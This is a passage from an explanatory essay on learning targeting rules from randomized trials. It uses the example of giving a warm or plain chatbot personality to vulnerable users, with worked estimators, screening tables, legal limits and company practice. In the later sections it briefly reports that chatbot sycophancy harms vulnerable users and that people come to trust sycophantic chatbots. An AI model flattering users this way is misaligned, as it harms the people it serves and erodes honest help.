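V(d) = E[Y(d(X))].

Compared with giving everyone the plain version, a rule gains an average of E[d(X)τ(X)] per user, where d(X) is 1 for users who get the warm version and 0 for the rest, and τ(X) is the average effect of warmth on users with characteristics X. If 95% of users gain 1 point from warmth and the vulnerable 5% lose 8, giving everyone the warm version gains 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points per user. Giving it to everyone except the vulnerable users would gain 0.95.

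In a trial with equal arms, about half the users happen to get the version that a given rule prescribes. The inverse-probability-weighted estimate uses only these users, and divides each score by the chance of that match:

V̂(d) = (1/N) Σ 1{Tᵢ = d(Xᵢ)} Yᵢ / P(Tᵢ = d(Xᵢ) | Xᵢ).

This estimate is unbiased but noisy. If every user scored exactly 50 and 1,020 of 2,000 users happened to match the rule, the estimate would be 51. The doubly robust estimate avoids this problem by starting from a prediction and using the matching users only to correct it:

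V̂(d) = (1/N) Σ [ μ̂_d(Xᵢ) + 1{Tᵢ = d(Xᵢ)} (Yᵢ − μ̂_d(Xᵢ)) / P(Tᵢ = d(Xᵢ) | Xᵢ) ],

where μ̂_d(Xᵢ) is the predicted score under the version the rule prescribes. Even a model that predicts 50 for everybody cuts the standard error in this trial from 1.3 points to 0.6.

### Choosing a rule from trial data

The most direct approach is to give the warm version to every user whose estimated conditional effect is above zero. If the estimates were correct, no rule based on the same characteristics could do better. But the rule may be too complicated to explain, and it may depend on characteristics the company has no right to use.

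In Kitagawa and Tetenov's method, empirical welfare maximization, the company first lists the rules it would accept, then estimates the value of each and picks the highest. The list might contain every rule of the form "warm for users with a vulnerability score below c", and the computer would try each value of c.

The usual measure of success is regret, the average shortfall from the best rule on the list. Kitagawa and Tetenov proved that when the assignment probabilities are known, regret is at most a constant times

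(M/κ) √(v/n),

where M is the range of the scores, κ is the smallest probability of being in either arm, and n is the number of users. The VC dimension, v, measures how flexible the listed rules are. It is the largest number of users that those rules can divide in every possible way, which is 1 for a single cutoff. Quadrupling the trial halves the bound.

No other method can improve on that rate in general. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of this literature, gives a lower limit on worst-case regret of about 0.03M√(v/n). With 2,000 users and a list of rules flexible enough that v is 20, the limit is 0.3 points, while even perfect targeting would add only 0.4 points to the value of giving every user the warm personality. The worst case may be far from any real trial, since proofs of this kind often rely on implausible data, but the calculation is still a good argument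 for a short list of simple rules.

*Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017) uses small decision trees as the list of candidate rules. Unlike a causal tree, a policy tree splits users only where the better choice differs. If warmth helped one group by 1 point and another by 10, a policy tree would keep the groups together, because both should get the warm version.

To grow the tree, they give each user the DR-learner's pseudo-outcome φ, calculated with models fitted on other users, and look for the tree that maximizes

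Σ (2d(Xᵢ) − 1) φᵢ.

A rule's score is the sum of φ over the users it gives the warm version, minus the sum over all other users. A tree of depth 1 uses one split to divide users into two groups, and the algorithm gives a group the warm version if its values of φ add up to more than zero. A tree of depth 2 uses up to two splits to place each user in a group.

Athey and Wager tried this on data from GAIN, a Californian program that offered welfare recipients education and help with finding work. They had 28 characteristics for 19,170 people. They set the program's cost at $140 per quarter, about its average effect on income, so only good targeting could produce a gain. They then compared the value of each rule with that of its exact opposite, using people whose data had not been used to fit the rule. The difference was $81 per quarter for a depth-2 tree, $80 for a thresholded causal forest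 and $50 for a depth-1 tree. Each figure has a standard error of $28, so the ranking is uncertain, but the depth-2 tree, which sorts each person with at most two yes-or-no questions, seems to have done about as well as the forest.

They also used race and gender when calculating φ, then kept both out of the tree. A chatbot company could do the same with any characteristic that improves the estimates but would be an unfair reason to treat people differently.

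### Good rules from poor estimates

Choosing a personality for each user requires only the sign of the effect, not its size. For example, one model might predict an effect of 0.55 points for everybody, and another might predict +0.1 for most users and −0.1 for the vulnerable ones. The second model's estimates are slightly worse, with a mean squared error of 3.89 against 3.85. But if warmth goes only to users with a positive predicted effect, the second model gives the perfect rule, with an average gain of 0.95 points, while the first gives warmth to everyone, with an average gain of 0.55. Mistakes about the sign are also most likely where the true effect is close to zero, so the wrong personality makes little difference there.

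This is why the theorems for simple rules don't require accurate conditional effects. It also makes it somewhat less worrying that causal forests tend to pull the estimates for a rare group towards the average. If 30% of the trees separate the vulnerable users, the forest's estimate for them is about −2 points instead of −8, which still leads to the right decision. The estimate has the wrong sign only if fewer than about 6% of the trees separate them.

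Abrupt differences can still be hard to find. Athey and Wager simulated a treatment that not everyone took when offered, with an effect of either +0.5 or −0.5 depending on two characteristics. Their trees began to find the right splits consistently only when the sample reached between 2,000 and 4,000 people, even though the two groups were the same size.

### Checking the rule on other users

The chosen rule had the highest estimated value partly because of luck. Suppose warmth makes no difference to anyone, and a researcher splits 2,000 users in half by an irrelevant yes-or-no question and writes a rule that gives warmth to whichever halves seem to benefit. On the same data, the rule appears to gain 0.5 points per user on average over the plain version, nearly the gain from giving everyone warmth in the main example. On new users it gains nothing. In the stroke trials, rankings that looked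 excellent in training failed on held-out patients, so nobody should deploy a rule based on its training results.

Athey and Wager recommend cross-validation, which means learning a rule from nine tenths of the data, estimating its value on the remaining tenth, and repeating until each tenth has been held out once. This evaluates the procedure for learning rules, not the final rule, because each round can produce a different rule. With GAIN, the depth-1 tree selected high-school graduates in six rounds and people with children in the other four. To evaluate a particular rule, a company needs users whose data wasn't used to choose it.

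Researchers can also use held-out data to choose how complicated the rule should be. In one method that Opocher describes, they find the best rule at each level of complexity in one part of the data, then keep the rule with the highest estimated value in another part. Picking the highest estimate again makes it slightly too high, so they should estimate the chosen rule's value on a third group of users.

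### A screen for vulnerable users

In practice a company can't see who is vulnerable. Suppose it has a questionnaire with 80% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80% of vulnerable users, and 90% specificity, meaning that it leaves 90% of the others unflagged. Flagged users get the plain version. Among 1,000 users:

| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, plain version | 40 | 95 |
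| Unflagged, warm version | 10 | 855 |

The rule gains (855 × 1 − 10 × 8)/1,000, or about 0.78 points per user, compared with 0.55 if everyone gets the warm version. But 95 of the 135 flagged users, or 70%, are not vulnerable and miss out on the warm version, which would have suited them.

Whether to withhold warmth from flagged users depends on the ratio of harm to benefit. If warmth harms a vulnerable user by H points and benefits anyone else by 1 point, a user should get the plain version when their probability of being vulnerable is above 1/(1 + H). For H = 8, the threshold is 11%. Flagged users have a 30% probability of being vulnerable, so they should get the plain version even though most of them don't need protecting.

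At a prevalence of 0.5%, only 4% of flagged users are vulnerable, and screening produces an average gain of 0.89 points per user, less than the 0.96 from giving everyone the warm personality. With this questionnaire and these effects, screening is better than warmth for all only if more than 1.5% of users are vulnerable. At 0.07%, OpenAI's estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania, it would be better only if warmth harmed a vulnerable user at least 178 times as much as it benefited a user who is not vulnerable.

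### Weighing severe harm

A harm of that size is conceivable, because some harms are far worse than a few points on a scale. The next table returns to a prevalence of 5% and adds a broader screen, which flags 95% of vulnerable users but also 30% of everyone else. It shows the gain per user for different values of H:

| Rule | H = 2 | H = 8 | H = 40 | H = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm for all | 0.85 | 0.55 | −1.05 | −14.05 |
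| First screen | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.46 | −2.15 |
| Broader screen | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.57 | −0.09 |
| Plain for all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule is the best of the four in one column. As the weight on harm grows, the company should flag more people. At a high enough weight, the harm to the few vulnerable users whom even the broader screen misses outweighs the benefit to everyone else. Someone at the company has to choose that weight, preferably before seeing which rule it makes best.

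Opocher reviews criteria that give more weight to whoever ends up worst off. These criteria may not protect the users whom warmth harms. A vulnerable user whose score falls from 70 to 62 is still better off than the average user, so a rule designed to raise the lowest scores might ignore that loss.

### When the effects are uncertain

With 100 vulnerable users in the trial, the estimated harm of 8 points has a standard error of 4. The first screen is better than warmth for all if the true harm exceeds 2.4 points, which has a probability of about 92% based on the trial alone. But the sceptical prior from the Bayesian causal forest example, with a standard deviation of 2 points for differences between groups, would shrink the estimated harm to about 0.7 points and make warmth for all the better choice.

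A company that doesn't trust any prior can compare worst cases instead. If the harm could be anywhere from 0 to 16 points, giving everyone the warm personality could fall 0.55 points short of the best available rule, and giving everyone the plain one could fall 0.95 short. The first screen would fall at most 0.10 short. This is a reasonable argument for screening, but it depends on the range of harm the company considers possible.

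Uncertainty can also distort the search for groups whose effects differ most from the average. Ranking groups by their expected squared difference can favor uncertain estimates, because that quantity equals the squared estimate plus its variance. A group with an estimated difference of 2 points and a standard error of 4 scores 20, while a group with an estimated difference of 3 points and a standard error of 1 scores 10. Alam and colleagues correct this by subtracting a penalty for the errors that a follow-up study would expose. They suggest a heavier penalty when the groups will guide treatment.

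### Doing no worse than the present default

Many companies would switch only with good evidence that the new rule was no worse than the present one. If the present default is warmth for all, the first screen changes nothing for unflagged users, so the whole gain of 0.225 points comes from the flagged 13.5%. In a 2,000-user trial, the estimated gain has a standard error of 0.33. Detecting the gain with 80% power takes about 33,500 users, or 4,500 if the trial enrolls only people the questionnaire flags.

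If the current default is the plain version, the company has to show instead that warmth helps unflagged users, which takes about 15,600 of them. A trial with 2,000 users would therefore usually leave a company with the default it already had, so the original choice, made before anyone has data, matters more than it may seem at the time.

Whether screening leaves vulnerable users "no worse" off also depends on what it is compared with. Compared with warmth for all, screening improves the average result for vulnerable users from −8 points to −1.6 and lowers everyone else's from 1 to 0.9. Compared with plain for all, it makes vulnerable users worse off by 1.6 points on average, because the questionnaire misses a fifth of them. A company that promised never to leave vulnerable users worse off than under the plain version could not adopt this rule, despite its higher overall average.

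### Redesigning the default or letting users choose

The company could redesign the warm version instead of sorting users. A redesign that harmed nobody would beat the first screen if it kept at least 82% of warmth's benefit, and the company would not need to know anything about its users. This may be achievable, because sycophancy mattered much more than a warm style in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. If sycophancy causes most of the harm, removing it for everyone is better than protecting only the users whom a questionnaire identifies.

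Letting users choose between the warm and plain versions works like a screening test whose sensitivity is the share of vulnerable users who pick the plain one. If 10% of other users also pick it, offering the choice does better than giving everyone the warm version only if at least 24% of vulnerable users pick the plain one. Fewer may do so, because people come to trust sycophantic chatbots. But users also know things about themselves that no questionnaire covers.

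Opocher describes work that adds a third option, letting users choose. A rule can then assign one version to some kinds of users, assign the other version to others, and let the rest choose. Such a rule can do better than assigning everyone a version or letting everyone choose. Estimating it requires a trial with a third arm in which users choose their version.

The company could also give flagged users the plain version but let them switch back. On these numbers, letting them switch raises the average only if non-vulnerable flagged users switch back at more than 3.4 times the rate of vulnerable ones. Many people would think adults should have this option even if it lowered the average slightly, and the benefit score doesn't count the value of deciding for oneself.

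### What changes after the trial

Researchers can ask trial participants 20 questions about loneliness and attachment, but a deployed assistant may have only an account's age and some chat history. If a classifier based on those signals identifies 40% of vulnerable users at the same specificity, the gain drops from 0.78 points to 0.62. According to Opocher, such proxies improve a rule only if the differences they capture outweigh their noise and the extra complexity. Researchers should record the signals that the deployed assistant will have during the trial and evaluate the rule on those.

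Asking the same questions at sign-up doesn't fully solve the problem. Unlike trial participants, who have little reason to hide their loneliness, users have a reason to hide it if they know that reporting it leads to a less friendly assistant.

Users' vulnerability also changes over time. If a quarter of vulnerable users recover within three months and an equal number of others become vulnerable, a flag set at sign-up identifies only about 63% of those who are vulnerable by then, and the gain falls to 0.70. Screening again would help, but it would also move people from one version to the other. A trial that assigned each person one version can't show what happens to someone who loses a warm assistant after three months. Measuring that effect requires randomizing people again partway through the trial.

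Replacing the chatbot's model is a larger problem, because the rule then needs a new test. A company could keep randomly assigning personalities to a small group of consenting users and re-estimate the rule after each update. It could also combine earlier trials, giving less weight to those that tested chatbots unlike the current one. Opocher reports that the best weights put more emphasis on avoiding bias from dissimilar studies when the aim is a good decision rather than an accurate estimate.

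Short trials tend to favor whichever version has the earlier benefits. If warmth improves mood within days but most of its harm takes a year to appear, a one-month trial might measure a harm of 2 points when the eventual harm is 8. In the table for different values of H, warmth for all looks like the best rule at 2 points.

Personalizing can also have effects of its own. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to a model that used their intake survey answers, one that used memory of their earlier conversations, or one that used neither. The 992 people in the analysis asked for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Personalization made no significant difference to closeness, reported self-disclosure, regret or acceptance of impossible suggestions.

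Personalization made people less inclined to take the model's advice after the first session, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the survey. The memory-based model had no earlier sessions to draw on yet, so its instructions to personalize may have caused the difference. People who used the survey-based model also ended up more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people who used the unpersonalized one. The personalized models tailored their advice to what people had told them and had instructions not to guess at anything else, so the trial provides little evidence about rules that infer vulnerability.

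To capture side effects like these, a company can randomly assign users to either the rule or the current default. This test is more realistic, but it would need about 248,000 users instead of 33,500 to detect the gain of 0.225 points, because most users get the same version either way.

### What companies do now

OpenAI mostly lets users choose ChatGPT's personality. Since December 2025, they have been able to turn its warmth and enthusiasm up or down, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, less warmth makes the tone more emotionally neutral but doesn't change how long or complete the answers are. Users can also pick a style such as Friendly, Candid or Cynical. OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* explains that the style does not change the safety rules and that saved memories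 can weaken or override it. These sources don't show whether the users who choose more warmth are the ones who benefit from it.

OpenAI does use a deployment rule for teenagers. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day when it is active and the age the user gave. Flagged accounts get extra protection from content such as graphic violence and romantic role play. The listed protections don't include making the chatbot less warm or less agreeable.

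When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it defaults to the safer version, which amounts to a low threshold for flagging. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict, and the default fits those priorities. Adults whom the model misclassifies can restore full access with a selfie. Mistakes about age are easier to correct this way than mistakes about loneliness, because users can prove their age. The announcement gives no error rates, so outsiders can't repeat the screening calculation for this rule.

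OpenAI also acts on single conversations. In October 2025 it reported that it had begun to reroute sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and its system can notify parents if it detects signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats. Testing a rerouting rule requires randomizing at the moment of detection. Comparing flagged conversations between users assigned a warm personality and users assigned a plain one would be misleading, because the assistant's warmth can affect which conversations the system flags.

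### What European law restricts

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort people's behavior in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the company did not intend this effect. The article does not list loneliness, although a serious mental illness could count as a disability. A company that gave lonely users a warmer assistant because they then stayed longer would run a much greater legal risk than one that gave them a plainer assistant to protect them. A company whose trial had measured a large harm in a protected group would also find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

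Data-protection law also limits the use of these estimates to protect users. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data about health, including mental health, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. A score for probable psychosis, calculated from someone's chats, would therefore very likely count as health data even if the user had never mentioned a diagnosis. It is less clear whether a loneliness score would. Consent to take part in a trial would not automatically cover screening in the deployed product.

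Screening can achieve less because users must consent to it. If 30% of users agree, and they are typical of the rest, the first screen raises the average gain from 0.55 points to only 0.62. A redesigned version that harmed nobody would also reach 0.62 if it kept 65% of warmth's benefit.
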